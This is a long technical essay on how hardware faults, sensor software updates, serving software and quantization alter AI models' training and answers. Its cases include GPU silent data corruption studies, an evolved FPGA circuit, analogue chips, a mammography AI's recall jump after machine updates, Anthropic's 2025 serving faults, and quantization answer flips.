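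When the loss spikes or a job crashes strangely, SDCHunter returns to a recent checkpoint and splits the cluster into two halves, which run the same steps on the same data. Whenever groups of GPUs within a half pass intermediate results to one another, the system computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the numbers. If both halves are healthy, all the hashes match. If they differ and it is unclear which half is wrong, a third copy run on spare machines shows which one. The operators then remove the suspicious group and resume training, usually within an hour.

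SDCHunter then searches for the individual chip offline. It replays the faulty step on the suspicious group and on a healthy one, this time fingerprinting every intermediate result. The first mismatch identifies the kernel and the GPU. Checking after every kernel adds about 680% to the running time, so checking the whole cluster this closely would be impractical.

The engineers couldn't identify a faulty GPU by rerunning the job on fewer machines and comparing the loss, because changing the number of GPUs affected the loss more than a faulty GPU had. Detailed monitoring can also hide the fault. When the team added it on two defective GPUs, error rates fell, perhaps because the monitoring altered the timing of the work.

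SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs by the time the team submitted the paper. Its reported detection rate of 100% covers only GPUs that engineers had already confirmed as defective, so faults that nobody found could not lower it. When the team introduced errors on purpose, SDCHunter caught 91% of them.

The larger weakness is that SDCHunter starts only after something has visibly gone wrong. AEGIS, a system built by Lei and colleagues, checks for errors continuously. It compares results that training already computes twice, and uses checksums to test a sample of other operations. Over 35 million GPU-hours it found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, or about one incident every eight days for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs.

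Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible training failure, so the other 15 would probably never have triggered a replay. The vendor's diagnostic tests, which take hours, identified two of eight faulty machines. On one faulty GPU, the team trained the same small model 50 times, and the loss deviated in only one run. Other checks later found another defective GPU that AEGIS had missed, and Lei and colleagues say they cannot rule out more undetected cases.

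### What unnoticed errors do to the weights

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such errors on a model. They took 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model on the same data, with a compiler that fixed the order of operations. All the healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference within a pair had to come from a fault.

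To measure the error in a single step, the team copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after every step, which prevented errors from building up. If g is the healthy machine's gradient and g′ the faulty one's, the relative error is

‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in g. The largest error in any step was 5.1% on the worst machine, and it stayed below 2% on 12 of the 15.

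Without the copying, the weights on the faulty machines drifted steadily away from those on the healthy one, but the loss stayed almost identical. One faulty machine made no errors for about 450 steps, then its weights began to diverge quickly. Most machines drifted at similar rates, although some made errors far more often than others.

Ma and colleagues conclude that an error acts mainly as a trigger. Many different sets of weights can give a similar loss, and a small disturbance can move training towards a different set. After that, the size and number of errors matter less.

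The team also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, by training it further on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On most faulty machines, the resulting model was about as accurate as the one from the healthy machine. On a mathematics test, for example, the healthy machine's model scored 37.2% and one faulty machine's model scored 36.8%, but the two gave different answers to 42% of the questions.

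That difference looks less alarming given that 57% of the answers changed when the team repeated the training on the healthy machine and only shuffled the data differently. Across the tests, the faults did not generally change more answers than a different shuffle did.

However, during training for CosmosQA, a reading comprehension test, the loss spiked on several faulty machines. When the spike came midway, training recovered and the final model performed normally, but on one machine it came near the end and the final model's accuracy was zero.

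In these experiments, the faulty machine did all the computation. In a large cluster, it would be one of many, and the software would average its gradient with those of healthy machines. This should dilute small errors, but one enormous value could still dominate the average.

### Which errors last

Researchers cannot choose where a real defect strikes. Two teams in 2026 therefore introduced errors on purpose.

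Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training small language models on a single GPU. A BF16 number has one bit for its sign, eight for the exponent that sets its scale, and seven for its digits. Only flips in the exponent measurably worsened the final loss.

The number format explains much of this. If both the old and the new value are ordinary numbers, a flip in exponent bit j, counted from zero, multiplies or divides the value by

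2^(2^j)

For j = 4 the factor is 65,536. A flip among the seven digits changes the value by at most half.

Errors in the backward pass did the most damage because they feed directly into the weight updates. Training software usually limits such damage by clipping the gradient g, which means multiplying it by τ/‖g‖ when its norm ‖g‖ is greater than a threshold τ. But if one corrupted value makes ‖g‖ infinite, this factor becomes zero and the whole gradient disappears. Altenbernd and colleagues warn that a single faulty GPU in a large cluster could in this way wipe out every machine's work for that step, though they did not test this on a cluster.

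When the team injected errors into each kernel in turn, the weights shifted in every run, including many in which the loss hardly changed. The effect on loss depended heavily on how often errors occurred. For one damaging type of error, the final loss was 4.77 with errors in one step out of ten, but 4.30, the same as without errors, with errors in one step out of a thousand. In longer runs, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. These error rates were far higher than those in real clusters, so the results show possible effects but can't be used to estimate how much damage to expect in practice.

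*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared immediate and lasting damage by measuring the gap in loss between a faulty run and a clean one, both at its largest and at the end of training. The errors that caused the largest jumps in loss often did not leave the largest gap at the end.

The effect on the loss depended on where in the attention step the error occurred. In this step, the model computes queries and keys, which determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens, and values, which hold the information drawn. Errors in the values caused large jumps in the loss, but these faded as training continued. Errors in the queries and keys barely affected the loss at first but left the largest gap at the end.

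Errors in queries and keys are hard to detect because the model converts its attention scores into proportions between zero and one, which hides the size of the error. The model still draws on the wrong tokens, and this affects later weight updates. An operator who watches only for spikes will therefore tend to miss these lasting errors, while catching others that fade.

Altenbernd and colleagues, by contrast, found that errors in the forward pass, which includes queries and keys, had mostly brief effects. The amount of corruption may explain the difference. In their comparison, Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, while Altenbernd and colleagues confined their errors to a small part of the chip. Both teams found that errors in the backward pass could do lasting damage.

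Xia and colleagues also tested milder errors on a model with about a billion weights, corrupting ten numbers at a time, roughly once per training step. The final loss was only 0.017 higher than in the clean run, but the corrupted and clean models agreed on the most probable next token at only 94.2% of positions. With the team's error protection on, agreement was 99.1%.

### Could anyone tell from the finished model?

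A defective chip can also corrupt the answers of a finished model, and Meta warns that such errors can reach thousands of users. Replacing the chip stops these errors. But an error during training changes the model's weights, so the change remains even when the finished model runs on healthy machines.

Severe damage is easy to detect, as with the model that scored zero. A smaller change is much harder to detect from behaviour, because there is no fault-free version of the model to compare it with. A developer could train a second model, but unless the second run repeated the first exactly, ordinary differences between runs could hide the fault's effect.

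A developer has a better chance of detecting such a fault if it trained deterministically and kept its checkpoints and data order. It can then replay the training from one checkpoint to the next on healthy GPUs. If the resulting weights differ from those saved in the next checkpoint, something went wrong in one of the two runs. Someone who has only the finished weights cannot make this check.

Ma and colleagues' results mostly support dismissing a change in average scores that is no larger than the effect of shuffling the data, since every model depends on such accidents. But the studies compared only some aspects of a model. A defective circuit can make similar errors repeatedly, often only for certain numbers, so its effects may differ in some respects from those of a random shuffle.

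| Study | Source of the errors | What the team measured |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Defective GPUs | Loss and intermediate results |
| Ma and colleagues | Defective machines | Intermediate results, gradients, weights, loss, and answers to multiple-choice questions |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | Deliberate bit flips | Loss, weights, size of the gradient, and attention scores |
| Xia and colleagues | Deliberate bit flips | Loss, weights, and agreement on the next token |

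None of these teams tested whether the model still refused dangerous requests, answered honestly or acted on the values its developers intended. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults during training, describes the faults' cumulative effect on a model's final behaviour as largely unexplored.

The measures they did use are poor substitutes. The loss is an average over a large amount of text that may contain almost no refusals, so a model's refusals could change while its loss stayed the same. Timing may also matter, because developers usually teach a model to refuse during late fine-tuning, and in Ma and colleagues' experiments a spike near the end of fine-tuning did the worst damage.

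These studies therefore give no evidence either way on whether a hardware fault can change a model's refusals or honesty. Researchers could test this directly with Ma and colleagues' pairs of machines. They could fine-tune the same model to refuse dangerous requests on both machines of a pair, repeat the training on the healthy machine with the data in several different orders, and check whether the fault changed more refusals than reordering the data did.

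## Hardware that cannot be swapped: evolved circuits, analogue chips and sensors

Engineers can identify a defective GPU by comparing its results with those of a healthy one. They can't do this for some systems, because the behaviour depends on the physical properties of one particular device and no specification defines what another device should do with the same settings.

### A circuit that evolved on one chip

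*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an extreme example. At the University of Sussex, Thompson used a procedure modelled on natural selection to design a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal connections software can rewrite. The chip had a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each of which could perform a simple logical operation on signals from its neighbours. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, and a string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and how it was connected.

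The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson provided no clock, which would have made the task easy, and allowed no parts outside the chip. Each cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long.

He started with 50 random strings, loaded each onto the real chip and played it five half-second bursts of each tone. The score was

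fitness = (1/10) · |k₁ · Σ i(1 kHz) − k₂ · Σ i(10 kHz)|

where each i is the output voltage added up over one burst. Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from parents chosen with a preference for high scores, with an average of 2.7 random bit changes each. No circuit in the first generation could do the task at all. By about generation 4,100 the last occasional errors had gone, and the whole run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

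Thompson then looked for the cells that the circuit needed. He traced every wire path to the output and found that about half the circuit was not on one. Next, a program fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value and left it fixed if the circuit still worked. The remaining 32 cells could not be fixed without harming performance, and some of them had no wire path to the output. Fixing one of these disrupted the circuit severely, although its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that such cells might affect their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

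The search almost missed some of these cells. In one corner of the grid, holding a single cell fixed reduced the score by too little for the program to detect, but holding all of those cells fixed had a clear effect. Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch the rare errors. Testing parts one at a time can therefore miss their combined effect.

Human designers avoid such surprises by dividing a system into parts and restricting how the parts can affect one another. They also treat each cell as a switch that is either on or off, although it is physically an amplifier that can take values in between. Thompson's procedure imposed neither rule and scored only the output, so a circuit could benefit from any physical effect on the chip, including those that the chip's logical description leaves out.

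### What happened when the circuit moved

To test how much the design depended on its location, Thompson loaded it into a different region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the population had recovered completely. When he moved this population back to the original region, its best circuit lost performance again, while another member worked perfectly. In later tests, the circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same type.

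The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. It worked perfectly across the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker for one of the two tones.

The 1,800 bits therefore did not fully specify the circuit's behaviour, which also depended on the patch of silicon and its temperature. Thompson proposed to make designs less dependent on a particular chip and its conditions by scoring each one on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. A design that relied on the quirks of one chip would then score badly. He thought this could work but was not certain it would, because no test could include every combination of conditions.

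### How much the later analysis explained

In 1999 Thompson and a colleague published an analysis that accounted for much of the circuit's behaviour. Popular accounts have tended to focus on what was puzzling about it. Science Frontiers had already reported in 1998 that Thompson admitted he had no idea how the device worked, and in 2021 Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* still singled out the apparently unnecessary parts that turned out to be essential.

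They began by drawing the circuit as if its cells were ordinary logic gates. The diagram had three parts, each containing feedback loops. Whenever the input went high, the gates in the first two parts settled into fixed states within 20 nanoseconds. The third part, which held the output, also stayed still. In each cycle the input stays high for 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz, so the circuit was inactive for almost all of the pulse it had to measure. Even so, it produced the right output within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end.

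The two researchers doubted this result and checked it. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They saw no activity in any of the loops, and a detector they built picked up no very brief circulating signals. Neither a computer simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips ever distinguished the tones. Something in the FPGA itself was storing the length of the pulse. They guessed that a stray capacitance slowly gained or lost charge, but could not confirm it.

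The researchers could explain most of what followed. When the pulse ends, the first part of the circuit starts to oscillate, and for about 100 nanoseconds the pattern depends on how long the pulse lasted. The other two parts turn this difference into a steady output. The puzzling unconnected cells lie beside or on the routes between the parts, where they slightly alter the signals' timing. When the researchers changed those delays in the simulation, the effect was similar to disturbing the cells.

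The researchers could also assess the circuit's long-term reliability without fully explaining how it worked. A circuit of this kind might run well for weeks and then behave erratically, which a short test would miss. They judged such a failure highly unlikely because each high half of the input cycle resets the circuit to a known state.

According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Bird and Layzell reported in 2002 that it was also difficult to explain how their own evolved circuits worked. This does not mean that nobody could ever explain them, and in Thompson's case a determined effort narrowed the unexplained behaviour to one small physical effect.

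### Analogue chips and mortal computation

Engineers who build analogue neural chips accept a similar dependence on physics to save energy. A digital chip represents a number as a pattern of bits, while an analogue chip represents it as a physical quantity such as a voltage or an electric charge. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that analogue chips can be much more efficient because their physics performs the calculation directly, but that small manufacturing variations then affect every result. A network can learn to compensate for the variations in its own chip, which makes it dependent on that chip.

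In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, named this "mortal computation". The learned values "are only useful for that specific hardware instance", he wrote in a passage quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), so the computation dies with the hardware. Ordinary computation is "immortal" because an operator can copy the weights to a new chip when the old one fails. The same paper places the boundary between software and hardware at the instruction set, the list of operations that every machine in a class must carry out, such as the one IBM's System/360 computers shared. An analogue network has no equivalent. *Training End-to-End Analog Neural Networks with Equilibrium Propagation* (2020) describes the distinction between network architecture and hardware architecture as blurred, because the circuit is the network.

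Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, measured what happens when a network moves from software to such a chip. The chip, BrainScaleS-2, multiplies an input by a weight by sending out a pulse of current. The strength of the current, I, represents the weight, and the duration of the pulse, Δt, represents the input. The pulse carries a charge

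Q = I · Δt

which is the product of the two. Charges from up to 128 inputs collect on one capacitor, which adds them up, and a converter turns the resulting voltage into a digital number.

The test used a small, three-layer network that recognised spoken keywords. There were twelve possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 8% of the time if all the answers were equally common.

| Training method | Accuracy in software | Accuracy on the chip |
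|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.8% | 12.3% |
| Retraining at the chip's low precision | 79.6% | 25.8% |
| Retraining with a software model of the chip | 76.0% | 41.0% |
| Retraining on the chip itself, 300 passes through the data | – | 66.8% |
| Software model, then 10 passes on the chip | – | 69.7% |
| Software model, then 50 passes on the chip | – | 70.1% |

The chip stores weights in six bits and inputs in five, but this explains little of the loss, since a network retrained at that precision still scored 79.6% in software. Most of the loss came from the chip's physical irregularities. Almost eleven hours of retraining on the chip recovered much of the accuracy, because every forward pass ran on the real circuits and the weights adjusted to the circuits' faults without anyone having to list them.

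Klein tried to list them in the software model by measuring how each multiplying element on the chip responded, how each column of elements saturated when many were active, and how much electrical noise each column produced. A network trained with this model scored 76.0% in software and 41.0% on the chip. A perfect model would have brought the two scores close together, so the gap in the table is a rough measure of what this one missed.

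Klein suspected that the order of the inputs was part of the explanation. He tested this by training two versions of a much more flexible model of the chip, one with the inputs in their true order and one with the order scrambled. Networks retrained with the ordered version scored 53.4% on the chip, compared with 44.5% for the scrambled version and 41.2% for the earlier model. The order of a sum also matters on digital chips, because of rounding, but on BrainScaleS-2 Klein attributes the effect to circuits that saturate differently depending on which charges arrive first. Networks retrained with the ordered version still scored lower than networks trained on the chip itself, which he attributes to further effects over time that he did not identify.

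After 50 more training passes on the chip, networks that had started from any of the three models scored between 71.6% and 71.9%, so a better model of the chip did not lead to a better final network. Training had compensated for effects that nobody had explained, though accuracy was still about nine percentage points lower than in software.

Because of noise, BrainScaleS-2 gives slightly different results when it repeats a calculation with identical inputs, so engineers cannot use deterministic replay to find faults as they do on digital hardware. They have to repeat each calculation many times and compare averages and spreads, which makes small or rare faults harder to detect. Training with artificial noise was the most effective protection that Klein compared, but only if the noise in training resembled the noise in use, and changes in temperature make that hard to maintain.

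If an analogue chip fails, an operator who has kept the digital starting version of the network can retrain it on a replacement, so not everything the network learned is lost. In Klein's experiment, the ten training passes on the chip took about 24 minutes. However, the retrained network is a new one and may make different mistakes from the old one. A manufacturer that sold a thousand such devices would have to vouch for a thousand slightly different networks, and testing one would provide only indirect evidence about the rest.

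### When the sensor changes

A system that runs on ordinary digital chips can still depend on particular equipment if it takes its input from a sensor. Let s be the object that the sensor observes, such as a breast in an X-ray machine, and let h be the process that turns it into an image. Then

x = h(s; sensor)

is the input that the model receives.

A new sensor can produce a different image of the same object. Someone who examines only the model will find nothing wrong, because the model still gives the same answers on saved images. The change is visible only if the sensor is treated as part of the system's configuration.

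Researchers in Aberdeen published a clear case in 2023. They tested Mia, a commercial AI program that reads mammograms, on 55,916 past screenings from a Scottish breast-screening service. Mia gives each screening a score between 0 and 1 and recommends calling the woman back for further tests if the score reaches a threshold. At the threshold its maker had set, Mia would have recommended recalling 47.7% of the women, while the service had recalled 5.0%. Mia's maker had trained it on images from several manufacturers' machines, including an older model from the company that made the service's machines, but nobody had evaluated it on the model the service used. The study used old records, so Mia's recommendations affected no patients.

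The maker calculated a new threshold from some of the local data, but the recall rate then jumped partway through the period, even though Mia itself had not changed. The jump came on a different date at each of four X-ray machines, and information stored with the images showed that each date matched a software update on that machine.

| Monthly recall rate | Before the update | After the update |
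|---|---|---|
| Mia | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The machines were updated on different dates, which makes this strong evidence that the update was the cause. A change in the women who attended, or in how the service ran, would probably have affected all the machines at once, and would be very unlikely to coincide with the update on each machine.

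The researchers traced the cause to the update but did not explain its effect. The update contained several changes that could alter an image, and the study did not separate them. The researchers kept one threshold for images from before the update and used a higher one for those from after it, which brought the recall rate down to 13.0%. On the test data, Mia would then have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found, while the first human reader had flagged 261. At the original threshold Mia would have flagged 298, so lowering the recall rate would have meant missing 21 more cancers.

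### Keeping track of the machines

A hospital that wants to anticipate such jumps needs to know which software its machines run and what each version changes. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected this information for 498 machines across the United Kingdom in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*. They found seven models, with between two and seven software versions in use for each. The radiation dose on Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard setting, and one screening centre used image processing that matched that of no other Siemens machine.

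The records were hard to use because makers store the settings in different places, often as strings of letters and numbers without a key, and release notes are not always complete. Accounts of the Scottish case disagree about the update. The Aberdeen team described a change from version 1.7 to 1.8 that roughly tripled the recall rate, but Mackenzie and colleagues name version 1.10.0.412 and describe a fourfold rise. The version matters for finding the mechanism. The notes for 1.10.0.412 list a higher dose for small breasts, and optional changes to how the software displays the breast's edge and implants.

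Mackenzie and colleagues also warn that hospitals sometimes cannot reverse an update, which removes the most direct way to find a cause. The audit shows how often the images could change, but it did not measure how any AI program responded to those differences.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study, suggests less conclusively that the Scottish case was not peculiar to one product. The study ran Google's mammography program at 12 sites without letting it influence care. The new data differed enough from the earlier data that the program needed a new threshold. Without staggered dates like those in Scotland, this shift is not evidence that a sensor was responsible, because it could have come from different patients as well as different machines.

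*Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) tested how seven features of the imaging process, including the version of the machine, affected 11 AI models. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*, these features affected radiologists as well as AI. People may therefore cope less well with other changes than the human reader in Scotland, whose recall rate stayed steady.

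The data available for training can make a program more dependent on one type of image. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a dataset in which 45.8% of the examinations came from a single combination of software versions on an older model of machine. Training data also tend to lag behind the equipment in use, because researchers can confirm that a mammogram was normal only after the woman's next screening.

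Hospitals can check for changes in the images by X-raying a phantom, an artificial object that stands in for a breast. Mackenzie and colleagues compared two images of the same phantom, taken five months apart on one machine, and saw higher contrast after an update. Hospitals can image a phantom as often as necessary, whereas repeating a patient's X-ray would expose her to more radiation. But the phantom in the audit was not very similar to a real breast, and the software may process the two differently.

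They see training AI on the unprocessed images, which contain more information and change less with updates, as a more fundamental remedy. Hospitals rarely store these images, so they would have to start saving them and send them to the AI separately. Radiologists would still read the processed versions.

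## The software between the model and the chip

The update in Scotland changed the images before they reached the AI program. A change to the serving software can alter a model's answers even when its input and weights stay the same.

### Why new hardware brings new software

Besides the compiler, kernels, sampler, batching and routing, this layer often includes compression of the weights, which saves memory.

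Much of this has to change for a different kind of chip. Kernels often rely on instructions that only certain chips have, and Google's AI chips, called TPUs, use their own compiler, XLA. A machine with less memory may need more heavily compressed weights. Anthropic splits each of its models across tens of chips, so ranking the possible next tokens means sorting numbers held on different chips, and the sorting method that suits an ordinary processor is too slow for this. An engineer who compares an old chip with a new one is therefore nearly always comparing two sets of software as well.

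In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on one type of GPU, with greedy decoding and one request at a time, and changed only the serving program. The largest gap between programs was on a test of school mathematics, where a small reasoning model scored 78.5% with the standard reference program and 61.9% with Ollama, a program popular on personal computers. On a different type of GPU, the gaps were about as large.

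Most of that gap came from two settings that a user would not normally see. Ollama added an extra marker to the start of the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. Ollama also penalised the model for repeating words, which harms step-by-step reasoning, and switching off the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points. The two gains add up to more than the original gap, so they probably overlap.

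Smaller differences remained after the team had matched the settings. The team compared the numbers layer by layer and found no single layer that caused them. Small differences in rounding built up until a different token scored highest. The large differences were easier to trace because each came from a setting that an engineer could switch off.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Three faults in this layer degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

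| Fault | Began | Models affected | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed from 4 September, complete by 18 September |
| Corrupted output on TPUs | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 28 August for the Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler fault in choosing the likeliest tokens | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

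The routing fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read up to a million tokens at once. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread the load between servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

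The routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, the next one would probably go there too. As a result, some people got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the change made that day had only worsened a fault that was already 24 days old, so an engineer looking only for a new fault from that date would not have found one.

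The second fault came from a misconfigured speed optimisation on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an answer to an English prompt might include a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. In its first public notice, which Willison quoted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Anthropic attributed the problem with Opus 4.1 to a single rollout, and the dates match this second fault. The full investigation later found the other two faults.

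### The fault behind the workaround

The third fault had a longer history. Claude's sampler leaves out very unlikely tokens. It adds up the tokens' probabilities, starting with the highest, until the total reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws only from the tokens it has counted. To do this, the software has to rank the tokens correctly.

Anthropic's models compute the probabilities in BF16, but the part of the TPU that handles them natively uses FP32. The XLA compiler can therefore convert some operations to FP32 to save time, and the setting that allows this is on by default. As a result, two steps that should have picked the same most probable token ran at different precisions.

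The second run described at the start shows how they could disagree. "Have" had a probability of 0.4665 and "know" had 0.4664. A step that works in FP32 puts "have" first. In this range BF16 can only represent numbers about 0.002 apart, so both probabilities round to 0.4668, and a step that works in BF16 may pick "know". At Anthropic, such disagreements sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

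Engineers had noticed this problem at temperature zero, and the December 2024 workaround handled that case. By 11 August 2025 they had reproduced the problem in a very short program. The program showed that the compiler was behaving as its makers intended. The engineers rewrote the sampling code so that the precisions no longer clashed, and removed the workaround.

The workaround had been hiding a compiler fault that affected approximate top-k, a shortcut for finding a chosen number of the most probable tokens without fully sorting the list. The shortcut's designers accepted that it might get some of the least likely of those tokens wrong, which should hardly matter. But the fault sometimes made it return completely wrong results and lose the most probable token, though only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

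The failure came from an interaction between the faulty shortcut and the removal of the workaround. The shortcut did no visible harm while the workaround was in place, and removing the workaround would have been safe if the shortcut had worked. Engineers testing the old system would have found that it chose tokens properly, and those reviewing the new code would have seen a correct repair to the precision problem. To catch the fault before release, they would have had to test the sampler without the workaround at a batch size that triggered the fault.

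Even then they might have missed it, because neighbouring operations and debugging tools affected whether the fault appeared. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's engineers eventually reproduced the fault in a small test program for the compiler team. The program gave correct results on ordinary processors, which suggested that the fault was in the TPU version of the operation.

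Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact search. The shortcut had been chosen for speed, but while investigating, the company's engineers discovered that the exact method was no longer much slower, which nobody had noticed before. The fix also changed the model's behaviour slightly, because it could alter which tokens just met the threshold. Anthropic warned that a few users might need to adjust their settings.

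### Why the tests missed the faults

Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations before releasing a change, made spot checks, and tried the change on a small group of servers first. These checks did not reveal the three faults. A problem that affects 0.8% of requests can lower an average score by at most 0.8 points, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between test runs. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

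An evaluation that sends its questions straight to a correctly configured server also cannot detect that the router is sending customers to the wrong one. After the incident, Anthropic decided to run evaluations continuously on its live systems, and gave the routing fault as an example of a problem they should catch.

That left users' complaints, which did not point to a single cause because the faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. Willison noted that complaints about declining model quality often turn out to be unfounded. That gives a company some reason to discount them, but in this case the faults were real.

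Outside engineers disagreed about what should change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests. A unit test checks one small piece of code against a known right answer. Such tests suit a sampler well, since anyone can write down a list of numbers and know which is largest. But a test could have caught the fault only if it used one of the batch sizes that triggered it. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind asked whether serving a model on three kinds of chip was worth the trouble.

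OpenAI had a similar problem that autumn, when users complained that Codex, its programming agent, had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a dedicated team's week-long search for the cause. The team found that some older hardware performed slightly worse and removed it. It also found a sampling bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. It found no single large cause and concluded that several small problems and changes in how people used Codex had combined.

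The Codex team made its system easier to trace. It added a feedback command that let engineers follow a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. The team also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn pieces of software on or off. Each switch can double the number of possible configurations, so 60 independent switches would allow about 10¹⁸ configurations, far more than anyone could test.

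### How quantization compresses a model

The faults at Anthropic and OpenAI were accidents, but operators also change a model's numbers on purpose, to make it smaller and cheaper to run. This technique, called quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits allow only sixteen possible values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one.

Suppose a group of four weights runs from −0.45 to 0.30. Sixteen evenly spaced values over that range are 0.05 apart.

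| Original weight | Stored number (0 to 15) | Weight after quantization | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.45 | 0 | −0.45 | 1 |
| −0.12 | 7 | −0.10 | 2 |
| 0.08 | 11 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 15 | 0.30 | 1 |

The file keeps the four stored numbers, along with the group's lowest value and step size. To use the weights, the chip multiplies each by its input and adds up the results. The original weights give −0.15 and the quantized ones give −0.05. With inputs of 3 and −3 for the two middle weights, the errors would have cancelled exactly. Whether quantization alters a result therefore depends on the input as well as the weights.

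Groups in real models are larger, often 64 weights, and a model has billions of weights. A common 4-bit format reduced one model of 27 billion weights from 54 to 17 gigabytes, which can determine whether it fits on a given machine. Some recent chips also have circuits built for particular 4-bit and 8-bit formats, which is another reason to use those formats.

### Steady accuracy, different answers

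Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested Clef, which has 27 billion weights, and a smaller relative called Clef-flash. Both models choose one option from a fixed list, such as which of 77 requests a bank customer is making. On 31,275 questions, the 4-bit version of Clef changed 1,000 answers. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another. The number of correct answers fell by six.

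The gains and losses nearly cancel even though the original model was right about 84% of the time and so had far more right answers to lose. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) explains that a model usually has a larger margin between its first and second choices when it is right, so its wrong answers change more easily. Clef's figures fit this explanation, with about 11% of its wrong answers changing but under 2% of its right ones.

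The serving program also changed in the comparison with the original. To separate the effects, Blagojevich and Sunderland varied one thing at a time on 2,400 of the questions and counted the answers that changed.

| What changed | Clef-flash (9 billion weights) | Clef (27 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of the program llama.cpp, same settings | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of the program vLLM, same settings | 0 to 20 | 0 to 22 |
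| A different serving program | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size of 8 instead of 1 | 8 | 15 |
| A different kernel for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| 8-bit quantization | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| 4-bit quantization | 139 | 84 to 136 |

Four-bit quantization had by far the largest effect. But the smaller effects are harder to trace, because some involve no deliberate change. The version of the software tested chose its kernel based on whether an optional package was installed, and nothing reported which kernel had run. An engineer who installed the package for an unrelated reason could have altered the model's answers without knowing it.

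The differences between vLLM restarts are stranger still, because the settings were identical. Blagojevich and Sunderland suspected that the program chose between two sets of kernels when it started. If so, a third start should have matched one of the first two exactly, but it didn't. For one 4-bit version, the third start differed from the second on 4 answers and from the first on 22. The first start had compiled the model from scratch and processed more questions, so either could be the reason. All the tests ran on one machine, and other hardware may behave differently.

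Engineers can predict fairly well which answers are at risk from quantization. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), which studies models that judge other models' answers, treats the effect of quantization as random noise added to the margin. If m is the original margin between two options and σ is the typical size of the noise, then

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

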